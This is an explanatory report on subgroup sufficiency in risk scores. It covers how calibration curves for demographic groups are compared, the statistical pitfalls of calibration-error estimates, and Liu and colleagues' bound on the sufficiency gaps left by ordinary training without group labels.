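# Subgroup sufficiency: matching calibration curves across demographic groups without group labels in training

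## What does it mean for a score to be sufficient across groups?

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a person to express how likely some outcome is, such as a borrower repaying a loan, a patient having a disease or a defendant being arrested again. The score is sufficient across demographic groups when people who share a score have the outcome at the same rate, whatever their race, sex or other group. Researchers on algorithmic fairness count sufficiency among three basic statistical criteria, along with equal rates of favourable decisions and equal error rates. It has drawn particular interest because ordinary machine learning sometimes comes close to satisfying it without special effort, even when the model never receives group labels.

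### Scores, ordinary training and the calibration curve

A classifier uses a person's recorded features, such as income and payment history, to predict whether an outcome will occur. Many classifiers first produce a probability, called the score, and compare it with a cutoff only if someone needs a yes or a no. For example, a bank's model might give an applicant a score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of repayment.

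A model learns to assign scores by training on past cases with recorded outcomes. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far a score was from the outcome. For a score of 0.8, the squared loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the borrower repaid and 0.8² = 0.64 if not. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training cases from a given family of models, with no added term for fairness or groups. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the "unconstrained learning" in the title of Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*.

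Minimising average loss pushes scores towards the actual frequency of the outcome. Suppose the training data contain many applicants whom the model cannot tell apart, and 60% of them repaid. If the loss is squared error, scoring them all 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.33, and scoring them all 0.5 gives 0.25. The lowest average loss is 0.24, from a score of 0.6. Real data rarely contain exact duplicates, so a model has to generalise from similar people, and its scores may be close to the true rates or some way off.

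To check whether a score is calibrated, an analyst takes people from outside the training data, sorts them by score, and computes the share at each score who had the outcome. The calibration curve plots that observed rate against the score. If 200 of 1,000 people with a score of 0.2 had the outcome, the point lies on the diagonal. A score is calibrated if its whole curve lies on the diagonal.

Calibration describes a group's average outcome. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn against reading a calibrated score as an individual's probability and note that calibration need not hold within subgroups. The 1,000 people who score 0.2 could be two-thirds people with an outcome rate of 0.05 and one-third people with a rate of 0.5. Their average would still be 0.2, so the overall calibration curve would look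 perfect at that score.

### Calibration by group and sufficiency

Write Y for the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), S for the score and A for the group. E[Y | S] stands for the average of Y among people with a given score, which is simply the outcome rate at that score. E[Y | S, A] is the rate among people with that score in one particular group. A score is calibrated by group when, at every score and in every group,

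E[Y | S, A] = S.

Each group's own calibration curve then lies on the diagonal. A score is sufficient when

E[Y | S, A] = E[Y | S],

that is, when each group's rate at a score equals the rate for everyone at that score. The groups' curves then coincide, on the diagonal or off it. Put another way, once a lender has the score, learning the applicant's group adds nothing to the prediction.

A score that is calibrated within each group is also sufficient. For example, if 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each of two groups have the outcome, the pooled rate at that score is also 70%. Each group's rate therefore equals the pooled rate, as sufficiency requires, and the same reasoning applies at every score. However, a sufficient score may not be calibrated. If the rate at a score of 0.7 is 60% in both groups, the pooled rate is also 60%, so the score is sufficient there, but it is 0.1 too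 high for both groups.

That kind of error is easy to repair. Barocas and colleagues prove that any sufficient score can be calibrated by group by replacing each score with its outcome rate, in this case 0.7 with 0.6. This works because the outcome rate at each score is the same in every group, so the same conversion table is correct for all of them. The table can be built from the overall rates, without group labels (records of which demographic group each person belongs to).

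Sufficiency also applies to scores that are not probabilities. A credit score from 0 to 100, for example, cannot be calibrated until it is converted to a probability. Barocas and colleagues used US Federal Reserve data from 2003 on about 174,000 people to plot the share of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers at each credit score who had avoided serious delinquency. The four curves matched reasonably well, so the score was roughly sufficient, and a suitable conversion would have made it roughly calibrated by group.

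Neither sufficiency nor calibration by group makes a score informative. Liu and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns everyone the average outcome rate of their group. This model is calibrated by group, and therefore sufficient, but it does not distinguish between members of the same group.

### The two gaps, with numbers

Real scores miss both targets by some margin, which Liu and colleagues measure with two averages. The sufficiency gap is the average, over people, of the distance between the outcome rate for everyone at a person's score and the rate at that score within the person's own group:

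sufficiency gap = E[ | E[Y | S] − E[Y | S, A] | ].

The calibration gap puts the score itself in place of the rate for everyone:

calibration gap = E[ | S − E[Y | S, A] | ].

Suppose 400 people have a score of 0.55. Of these, 300 are in group 1, and 180 of them (a rate of 0.6) have the outcome. The other 100 are in group 2, and 40 of them (a rate of 0.4) have the outcome. Altogether 220 of the 400 have the outcome, a rate of 0.55, so a single calibration curve for everyone has a point on the diagonal at this score. But group 1's rate is 0.05 above the common rate and group 2's is 0.15 below it. The sufficiency gap at this score is (300 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.15) / 400 = 0.075. The calibration gap is also 0.075, because the score equals the common rate.

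The table sets this case beside three others with the same group sizes.

| Score | Rate in group 1 (300 people) | Rate in group 2 (100 people) | Rate for everyone | Sufficiency gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, the score is too high for everyone, and the groups have different outcome rates at that score. Changing the score from 0.70 to 0.55 for all 400 people removes the shared error and halves the calibration gap. The sufficiency gap stays at 0.075 because the change moves both groups' points sideways by the same amount, without changing the distance between them.

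Both gaps are averages over people, so a small group has little effect on them. If the worked example had 9,900 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2, with the same rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the overall sufficiency gap would shrink to about 0.004, although the common rate would be nearly 0.2 too high for group 2. Liu and colleagues therefore also define each gap for a single group, which gives 0.05 for group 1 and 0.15 for group 2 with the original group sizes. Benger and Ligett raise the same concern about average-case measures in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*.

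Papers use different formulas for the sufficiency gap. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses a "group sufficiency gap" that compares the two groups' rates directly. In the worked example, this gap is 0.2, while the formula of Liu and colleagues gives 0.075.

### What the difference means for a doctor or a lender

Suppose the 0.55 is a patient's risk of a disease, and a doctor treats anyone whose risk is above one half because below that level the side effects outweigh the benefit. The doctor treats all 400 patients. By the doctor's own rule, this is right for the 300 in group 1, whose true rate is 0.6, but wrong for the 100 in group 2, whose true rate is 0.4. The doctor can't tell this from the score, and to correct for it would have to know both the patient's group and how far that group's rate is from the common rate.

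If a score is sufficient but 0.1 too high, a doctor who notices can correct it by subtracting 0.1 for every patient, whatever their group. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) describes calibration by group in terms of whether a predicted probability "has the same meaning" for people from different subpopulations. Sufficiency means that a score has the same meaning in every group, and calibration also requires the score to equal the probability of the outcome among people who receive it.

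A sufficient score does not guarantee sufficient decisions. Suppose a lender's score is the chance of repayment, calibrated within each group, and the lender approves applicants who score above 0.5. In group 1 it approves 100 people, 90 with a score of 0.6 and 10 with a score of 0.9, and 63 repay. In group 2 it also approves 100 people, but 10 have a score of 0.6 and 90 have a score of 0.9, and 87 repay. Each score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups, but approval implies a 63% chance in group 1 and an 87% chance in group 2. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that a single cutoff generally breaks sufficiency, even when the score equals the true probability given each person's features and group. They give a method for restoring it that uses group membership and, in general, some randomisation. The question of training without group labels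 mostly concerns the score rather than the decisions.

### Where the criterion comes from

The idea was already in use in admission testing in the 1960s. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, people who built and used admission tests had to consider whether the tests discriminated by race. In a 1966 research report, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined a test as biased for a subgroup if its predictions of the thing it was designed to predict are consistently too high or too low for that subgroup. Later authors usually cite Cleary (1968), *Test Bias*, a journal article on how well the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicts the college grades of Black and white students.

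Cleary compared the lines relating SAT scores to grades for Black and white students at three integrated colleges. The lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges, but at the southwestern one the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. Race played no part in computing an SAT score, so Cleary needed it only for the check. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, she got this information from an admissions office, a list of Black students from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs.

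Cleary's criterion is closely related to sufficiency, but it compares straight lines fitted to each group, while sufficiency compares outcome rates at each score, whatever the shape of the curve. Barocas and colleagues write that Cleary's condition follows from sufficiency. Hutchinson and Mitchell find the two equivalent when score and outcome are jointly normal, but warn that in general even a one-way implication can fail. They seem to be right, because if two groups share one curved relation between score and outcome but one group has mostly low scores and the other mostly high ones, the best straight lines through the two groups differ even though the curves coincide.

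Research on test fairness faded after 1976, and computer scientists returned to it about forty years later through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the score's false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated by race. Liu and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of calibration as a fairness criterion largely to that debate, which also revealed a conflict between calibration by group and equal error rates.

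Some authors use "calibration" for what this report calls sufficiency, and others treat "predictive parity" or "group calibration" as synonyms for it. In a 2021 paper, Creager and colleagues present a method that sorts the training data into artificial groups and trains a model to behave alike across them. In an appendix, they use "subgroup sufficiency" for the question of whether calibration curves match across demographic subgroups, in their case four groups defined by sex and a two-way division by race.

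### Three uses of group labels

Group labels can enter model development at three stages. In training, the fitting procedure uses them as an input feature or in a fairness term. In tuning, developers use results on held-out data to choose between candidate models or to decide how long to train and how strong a penalty to apply, and they use group labels if they break those results down by group. In evaluation, the labels are used to draw a calibration curve for each group from the finished model's scores.

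Organisations often lack group labels because privacy concerns, legal limits or ethical objections keep them from collecting any. Categories such as race are also hard to define, so even an organisation free to ask may not know what to record.

The phrase "without group labels" usually refers to training alone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares models that receive the group as an input with models that do not, and assesses both with a separate calibration curve for each subgroup. Checking sufficiency directly requires group labels even for models trained without them, because sufficiency is a comparison between groups.

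Group labels used in tuning are easier to overlook. In an experiment on detecting toxic online comments, Creager and colleagues trained their method without labels for which identity groups the comments mentioned. They then tuned it, and every method they compared it with, by accuracy on the worst-performing group in a validation set, which requires those labels. They acknowledge this and add that most settings will not offer such validation data, so the results give an optimistic view of all the methods.

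## How are gaps between groups' calibration curves measured?

The sufficiency gap and the calibration gap both depend on the true outcome rate at each score, which nobody observes. A test set has only a score, a recorded outcome and a group label for each of perhaps a few thousand people. Most scores belong to a single person, so the observed rate at that score is either 0 or 1. Analysts therefore pool people with similar scores, and how they pool them affects the measured gap.

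### From a test set to a number

Suppose a hospital checks a risk score on 800 patients, 600 in group 1 and 200 in group 2. The analyst divides the score range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of width 0.1, and the patients fall into only three of them. In each of these three bins, the mean score happens to be the same for both groups.

| Score bin | Mean score | Group 1 with the outcome | Group 2 with the outcome | Rate for everyone |
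|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.15 | 45 of 300 (0.15) | 19 of 100 (0.19) | 0.16 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 75 of 150 (0.50) | 15 of 50 (0.30) | 0.45 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 120 of 150 (0.80) | 32 of 50 (0.64) | 0.76 |

A group's expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between its mean score and its outcome rate, where each bin counts in proportion to the group's members in it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a proposed procedure for auditing clinical risk models, give the formula. For group a it is

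ECE(a) = Σ (people of group a in the bin / people in group a) × | outcome rate − mean score |,

with the sum running over the bins and the rate and mean score covering group a alone. Group 1 has an ECE of (300 × 0 + 150 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.05) / 600 = 0.025. Group 2 has (100 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.11) / 200 = 0.085. For all 800 patients together the ECE is only 0.0075, because the two groups' errors largely cancel.

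Liu and colleagues compute a plug-in estimate of the sufficiency gap from the same kind of table, using the observed rate in each bin in place of the true rate at each score. In the middle bin, group 1's rate differs from the common rate by 0.05 and group 2's by 0.15. The average difference over all 800 patients is 0.041.

The plug-in estimate can be above zero even when the groups' calibration curves match, because it treats everyone in a bin as if they had the same score. ECE avoids this error by comparing a group's rate with that group's own mean score. Suppose a score is calibrated by group, and in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 everyone in group 1 scores 0.51 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.59. The rates are then 0.51 and 0.59, and if the groups are the same size, the estimated gap is 0.04 although the true gap is zero. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer people in each.

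Liu and colleagues say that their estimate varies with the number of bins, and they leave its statistical properties to future work. They used ten equal-width bins on a dataset of about 49,000 people. On a dataset of about 7,000 criminal defendants, they switched to eight quantile-based bins because some of the ten equal-width bins held too few people.

### Other ways of pooling scores

According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the most popular version of ECE uses fifteen bins of equal width. These bins work badly when scores cluster in a narrow range. If a disease affects 7% of patients, most scores fall in the lowest bin or two, and the analyst learns little about the curve's shape there. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the opposite case, where modern models give high probabilities and the last few bins get nearly all the weight.

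Equal-count ECE, or Q-ECE (Q for quantile), sets bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of people. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found it less biased than the equal-width version. Because the choice of bins can bias the result, Roy and colleagues compute both versions for each group and report how well the two versions agree. Comparing two groups' curves requires the same boundaries for both, but if the groups' scores are distributed differently, those boundaries can't give both groups equal-count bins.

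Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within any bin. If people who score 0.52 have a rate of 0.42, and an equal number who score 0.58 have a rate of 0.68, the bin's mean score and rate are both 0.55, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Averaging over bins can also mask large errors in one region. Roy and colleagues therefore also report the error in each group's worst bin, although chance is likely to have affected that bin's error the most.

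Smoothed ECE (smECE) has no bin boundaries. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it averages the residuals of people with nearby scores, where a residual is a person's outcome minus their score, using a bell-shaped weighting. It then averages the absolute value of the result. The procedure searches for the bell width that equals the smECE it produces, so the analyst does not have to make an arbitrary choice, but errors that change sign within that width still cancel. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) report smECE alongside binned ECE with ten bins in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*

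### How the summaries disagree

Reports usually give either the difference between the groups' ECEs or the largest ECE, called the worst-group calibration error. Neither measures how far apart the groups' calibration curves are. The table shows three cases, each with two groups of equal size and the same spread of scores.

| Group 1's rate at score s | Group 2's rate at score s | Distance between curves | Difference in ECE | Worst-group calibration error | Sufficiency gap |
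|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s + 0.1 | s − 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| s − 0.1 | s − 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s | s − 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

ECE measures the size of calibration errors but not their direction. In the top row, the score is 0.1 too low for group 1 and 0.1 too high for group 2. Both groups have an ECE of 0.1, so the difference is 0, although the curves are 0.2 apart. In the middle row, the curves coincide, and the difference in ECE is again 0. Differences in ECE alone therefore cannot distinguish the top row, which is the worst case, from the middle row, which satisfies sufficiency.

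The worst-group calibration error is 0.1 in all three rows. It suits an analyst who wants calibration by group, since it reaches zero only when every group is calibrated. Hansen and colleagues prefer it to an average over groups because an average raises fairness concerns when groups overlap or differ in size. A small worst-group error also means that the curves are close together, since they all lie near the diagonal, but a large one does not indicate whether they coincide.

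### The score and the confidence

Many deep learning papers instead report the calibration of the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A patient with a score of 0.2 gets the prediction "no disease" with a confidence of 0.8. Confidence is calibrated if predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) note in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* that this approach assumes the user cares only about the predicted class.

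Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, mention both usages and call them mathematically equivalent when there are two classes. The score determines the confidence, but calibrated confidence does not imply calibrated scores, because people who score 0.8 and people who score 0.2 both get a confidence of 0.8.

Two groups can both have a confidence ECE of 0 even when their calibration curves differ. Suppose half of a group scores 0.8 and half scores 0.2, and both scores are 0.1 too high, so the true rates are 0.7 and 0.1. Every prediction has a confidence of 0.8. The positive predictions are right 70% of the time and the negative ones 90%, so overall they are right 80% of the time and the ECE is 0. In a second group, the same scores are 0.1 too low, so the true rates are 0.9 and 0.3. The positive predictions are right 90% of the time and the negative ones 70%, which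 again gives an ECE of 0. The two groups' calibration curves are 0.2 apart at both scores.

### The noise floor

A perfectly calibrated group will almost never have a measured ECE of exactly zero. If ten people in a bin each have a 50% chance of the outcome, often four or six of them will have it instead of five. ECE takes absolute values, so deviations in either direction count as calibration error.

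Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this effect folding in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. If the true error in a bin is zero and the estimated error has a normal distribution with standard error σ, the expected absolute value of the estimated error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. For a bin with m people and an outcome rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)/m).

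In a perfectly calibrated group of 100 people with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, each of ten bins holds ten people. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over these scores is π/8, or about 0.39, so σ averages 0.39/√10 ≈ 0.124, and the expected ECE is 0.80 × 0.124 ≈ 0.10. With 10,000 people, each bin holds 1,000, σ averages 0.0124, and the expected ECE is about 0.01. In general, the expected ECE is roughly 0.31 × √(bins/people), which gives about 0.03 for a group of 1,000 in ten bins.

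These figures make a direct comparison of ECE between a small and a large group nearly meaningless. If the group of 10,000 has a true calibration error of 0.05 at every score, its measured ECE will be about 0.05, and the perfectly calibrated group of 100 will have an ECE twice as high. The hospital example has the same problem. With these bin sizes, a perfectly calibrated group 1 would show an ECE of about 0.023, so its measured 0.025 is no sign of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated group 2 would show about 0.04, roughly half of its measured 0.085.

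Taking the maximum over groups increases the upward bias in estimated ECE. If a model were perfectly calibrated for each of 20 separate groups of 100 people, the largest estimated ECE would typically still be about 0.15. Multicalibration is even harder to measure because it covers far more groups.

The plug-in estimate of the sufficiency gap also has a noise floor, but averaging over everyone makes it look small. If a group of 10,000 people and a group of 100 have identical, perfectly calibrated curves, the estimate is about 0.002 for everyone together and about 0.10 for the small group alone. A low overall estimate is not very reassuring, because the same averaging hides real gaps in small groups.

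Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the effect on real data from 40,830 heart-attack patients. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality to 8,830 of them and measured the average distance between a smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal in samples of the rest. For the same model, that distance averaged 0.013 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in samples of 32,000. With 500 patients, the distance would have been about 0.012 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

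*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) similarly compared a set of images from light-skinned patients with a smaller subsample of the same set. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, so comparing the full set with an equally small set of images from dark-skinned patients could show a disparity caused by sample size alone.

### Bands, corrections and tests

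Drawing the curves with confidence bands shows their uncertainty. Liu and colleagues add 95% binomial bands to the outcome rates in each score bin and treat overlapping bands as a sign of sufficiency, which is too lenient. In the hospital's middle bin, group 1's band (about 0.42 to 0.58) overlaps group 2's (about 0.17 to 0.43), but a 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 0.35 and excludes zero. An interval for the difference, adjusted for the number of bins examined, is the better check. Very small groups also have bands so wide that they overlap with almost anything.

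Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They resample each group's test set 200 times with replacement, recompute the calibration error each time, and report the middle 95% of the results. They recommend giving this interval and the calibration curve for every group, instead of a difference or ratio between groups. The curve is essential for sufficiency because separate intervals for calibration error don't show whether the groups' errors run in opposite directions. The bootstrap also doesn't remove the noise floor. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that each resampled estimate is itself folded, which pushes the interval upwards, and that the interval can never contain zero, even for a perfect model.

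Several methods correct the bias directly. The bias in squared errors is easy to correct, because the expected square of an estimated error is the true square plus the sampling variance, which the analyst can estimate and subtract. Petersen and colleagues combine this correction with equal-count bins, using as many bins as they can while the curve keeps rising and each bin has at least ten people. In simulations with known true calibration, their measure depended less on sample size than ordinary ECE did.

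Sadatsafavi and colleagues keep the absolute error and search for the true error that would, on average, produce the observed one. If the observed error is below the noise floor, the estimate is zero. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, their best method reduced the average error from 0.0245 to 0.0083. On the heart-attack data, it reduced the 0.013 measured with 500 patients to 0.0067, compared with 0.0039 with 32,000 patients. It overcorrected a little when the model was moderately miscalibrated. The method needs only an estimate and a standard error at each score, so it should also work for the distance between two groups' curves, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues did not try this.

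Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest makes the bias equal across groups, but it discards data, so a difference may disappear only because the test has lost power.

A permutation test avoids the floor by comparing the measured gap with gaps that arise by chance. The analyst shuffles the group labels among people in the same score bin, recomputes the sufficiency gap, and repeats this many times. If the score is sufficient, the measured gap should be about as large as the shuffled gaps. The bins have to be narrow, because in a wide bin, differences between the groups' scores will look like a violation of sufficiency.

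Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, use a test that needs no list of groups in advance. They train models on part of the data to predict where the true risk departs from the score, using features such as age, sex and the location of a skin lesion. They then check whether the predicted errors hold up on other patients. The test rejected calibration for the winning model of a 2020 skin-cancer contest on both of their datasets, and age stood out as the main demographic factor. But they set the tolerance to zero, so the result shows that some group is miscalibrated without showing by how much. One of the datasets had 603 images, of which 22 came from people with the fourth of six skin types and none from people with the two darkest, so the test could not assess calibration for those two types in that dataset.

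Petersen and colleagues found that comparing calibration across groups reliably takes a lot of data. In a dataset of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, they kept a fifth for testing and examined 41 groups of at least 100 people. The estimates for small groups were so uncertain that they judged reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. In a depression study with about 160,000 people in the test set and at least 2,000 in each group, they could tell that some groups were clearly better calibrated than others. The poorly calibrated groups tended to be small.

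### Borrowing strength from other groups and from unlabelled people

Merging small groups into a larger one reduces noise but hides any differences between them. As a compromise, Ji and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own three-parameter calibration curve, and all the groups' parameters come from a shared distribution. The model pulls a group's curve towards the others when the group has few recorded outcomes, and follows the group's own data when it has many. It gives a range of plausible curves for each group. If a small group's true curve differs from the others, the model will make it look closer to them than it is.

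Their main purpose is to assess fairness when outcomes are scarce. Here "unlabelled" people are those whose score and group are recorded but whose outcome is unknown. Ji and colleagues fit each group's curve to the people with known outcomes, use the curves to estimate the chance that each remaining prediction is right, and combine the two sets. This greatly reduced the error in their estimates of, for example, the difference in accuracy between groups. To show why unlabelled data are needed, they simulated a test set in which a minority made up 20% of the people, 20% of each group had the outcome, and the model detected 95% of cases in one group and 90% in the other. An analyst would need at least 96,000 recorded outcomes for a 95% chance of estimating the difference in detection rates to within 0.01.

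People without recorded outcomes help less with sufficiency. They show how many members of each group have each score, which matters for the averages, but they give no information about the outcome rate at a score. The distance between the curves must therefore be estimated from people with recorded outcomes and from the model's assumptions.

### Which measures can be tested from data?

Some problems with ECE would remain even with very large samples. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, call a measure testable if an analyst can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, whatever the population, and actionable if a small value guarantees that decisions based on the score will be nearly as good as they could be. ECE is actionable, but it is testable only for scores that take a limited set of values, such as credit grades.

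Their example, with numbers added, shows why. Suppose 75% of people have the outcome and the model's inputs identify exactly who they are. A model that gives everyone 0.75 has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 0.749 to those who will have the outcome and 0.751 to those who won't, each score changes by only 0.001, but the outcome rate becomes 1 at one score and 0 at the other, and the ECE jumps to 0.376. When scores vary continuously, a sample can't rule out such jumps between the scores it contains. Binning hides these jumps by averaging over them.

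The exact sufficiency gap is fragile in the same way. In the earlier example, 400 people have a score of 0.55, their groups have rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap is 0.075. If group 1's scores rise by 0.001 and group 2's fall by 0.001, each score belongs to a single group, so the overall rate at each score equals that group's rate and the gap is exactly 0. A binned estimate would still be 0.075, which is more useful to a doctor who can't tell 0.549 from 0.551. For continuous scores, the binned gap is better seen as a measure in its own right than as an approximation to the exact gap.

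One testable alternative is the distance from calibration, which measures how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. In the example above it is at most 0.001, yet a decision-maker who acts on scores of 0.75 or more would be wrong about every person, so a small distance does not guarantee good decisions. Rossellini and colleagues propose the Cutoff Calibration Error, which is the largest gap, over all intervals of scores, between the number of predicted outcomes and the number that occur, divided by the total number of people. In the hospital's group 2, the worst interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The scores of the 100 patients in that interval add up to 60 expected outcomes, but only 47 occurred, so the error is 13/200 = 0.065.

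They prove that this measure is testable, and that a small value protects any user who acts on scores above a cutoff. Their guarantee is loose for groups of ordinary size. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 22/√n of the true value, which is 0.22 for a group of 10,000. The typical error is far smaller, but by the same sort of normal approximation as before, a perfectly calibrated group of 100 would show a Cutoff Calibration Error of about 0.06, so small and large groups are still not directly comparable.

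*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that no testable measure can give the full guarantee to users who treat each score as true and choose their best action. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a measure called rankECE and proves that it is testable and gives guarantees for decisions. *V-ECE* (2026) keeps the usual ECE but changes the estimator, learning the calibration curve on part of the test data and measuring the error on the rest. Its estimates have a limited downward bias instead of the usual upward one, so a small group would tend to look better calibrated than it is, whereas ordinary ECE makes it look worse.

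All of these measure a score's distance from the diagonal, but an analyst can adapt them to sufficiency. The analyst first replaces each score with the outcome rate for everyone at that score, estimated on separate data. This step, which also repairs a sufficient but miscalibrated score, removes the error that the groups share. Any calibration error that remains within a group is a departure from the common curve. If the test set has no group labels, the analyst may have to guess them, which introduces further errors.

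## Does ordinary training already match the curves?

Ordinary training often brings the groups' calibration curves close together, even when the model never sees a group label. A 2019 theorem by Liu and colleagues explains why. If a score predicts nearly as well as the best possible score that also uses everyone's group, its sufficiency gap and its calibration gap must both be small. The theorem applies however the score was produced, so whether ordinary training matches the curves depends on how close its score comes to predicting as well as the best one.

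### The excess-risk bound

Liu and colleagues call the ideal score the calibrated Bayes score, B = E[Y | X, A]. It gives each person the true outcome rate among people with the same recorded features X and the same group A. For example, if 30% of women with a certain age, blood pressure and smoking history develop a disease, each of them scores 0.3. Everyone who scores 0.3 has a true rate of 0.3, whatever their group, so B is calibrated by group and therefore sufficient. Nobody can compute B in practice, because the true rates are unknown.

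A score's risk is its average loss over the whole population, as opposed to the training cases. Its excess risk is its own risk minus the risk of B. The theorem is

max(calibration gap, sufficiency gap) ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ).

The constant κ depends on the loss. It is 1 for squared loss. For logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, it is about 2.9 if the logarithm has base 2. A second version covers a single group that makes up a share p of the population:

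gap within the group ≤ 2 √(excess risk / (p κ)).

If a model has an excess risk of 0.0025 under squared loss, its scores typically differ from B by 0.05, and the first bound is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. For a group that is a tenth of the population, the second bound is 2 × √0.025, or about 0.32. Both guarantees are weak, even though the model is rather good. The first bound guarantees an overall gap of at most 0.02 only if the excess risk is at most 0.000025.

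### Why the bound holds, and why it is loose

The proof is simplest for squared loss. A person's outcome equals B plus a deviation that averages zero among people with the same features and group. No score built from features and group can predict that deviation, so it adds the same amount to every model's risk. The excess risk is therefore the average squared difference between the score and B, E[(S − B)²]. For other losses, this average is at most the excess risk divided by κ.

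For people in one group who share a score, the outcome rate is the average of their values of B, so the distance between the score and that rate is the absolute value of their average error, S − B. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the calibration gap cannot exceed the average absolute error, which cannot exceed the root mean square error, √(excess risk). In the example, the calibration gap is at most 0.05, a quarter of the theorem's bound.

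To bound the sufficiency gap, Liu and colleagues start from the fact that B has no gap, then bound how far the common rate and the group's rate can each move when S replaces B. The loose inequalities they use produce the factor of 4. A more direct argument avoids this factor. At a given score, the group's rate is the score minus the group's average error, and the common rate is the score minus everyone's average error. The two rates therefore differ by the distance between the group's average error and the overall average. Because these distances are deviations from a mean, their root mean square cannot exceed the root mean square of the errors themselves. So √(excess risk) bounds the sufficiency gap too.

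The single-group version works the same way, except that the whole excess risk might fall on one group. If a tenth of the population accounts for all of the 0.0025, the average squared error within that tenth is 0.025 and the bound is √0.025, or about 0.16. The appendix proof by Liu and colleagues gives a factor of 4 for a single group's sufficiency gap, while the theorem states a factor of 2. The direct argument gives a factor of 1, so the theorem's bound holds.

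Even with the smaller constant, the bound can be far above the real gap, because excess risk includes errors that don't affect calibration. Suppose that half of each group has a true rate of 0.3 and half has 0.7, and that a crude model scores everyone 0.5. The excess risk is 0.2² = 0.04, so the theorem's bound is 0.80, but both gaps are zero because the average true rate in each group is also 0.5.

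The bound also can't certify a particular model, because the model's excess risk depends on the risk of B, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge generally can't be determined from experimental data. The theorem is more useful for explaining what makes the gaps larger or smaller.

### Three sources of excess risk

For squared loss, the excess risk splits into three amounts that add up exactly:

- **Shortage of data:** the risk of the trained model minus the risk of the best model in the same family.
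- **Simplicity of the model:** the risk of the best model in the family minus the risk of E[Y | X], the best possible score from the features alone.
- **Missing group information:** the variance of B across groups among people with the same features, averaged over everyone.

A larger training set reduces the error caused by limited data. The error caused by an overly simple model remains however much data there is, but a richer family of models can reduce it. This second error can make the groups' calibration curves differ. For example, if a model underestimates how steeply a disease becomes more common with age, it might give the same score to an 80-year-old with low blood pressure and a 50-year-old with high blood pressure, although the older person's true risk is higher. A group with more old people then has a higher outcome rate at that score.

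More data and a more flexible model cannot make up for missing group information. Suppose a set of people have identical features, but half are in group 1, with an outcome rate of 0.6, and half are in group 2, with a rate of 0.4. The best score based on the features is 0.5 for all of them. The variance of B is 0.1² = 0.01, so the excess risk is 0.01, and the sufficiency gap is 0.1 because each group's rate is 0.1 away from the common rate. Even an infinite training set and an arbitrarily flexible model would still produce a score of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. Here the gap equals √(excess risk), so the constant of 1 in the direct argument cannot be lowered.

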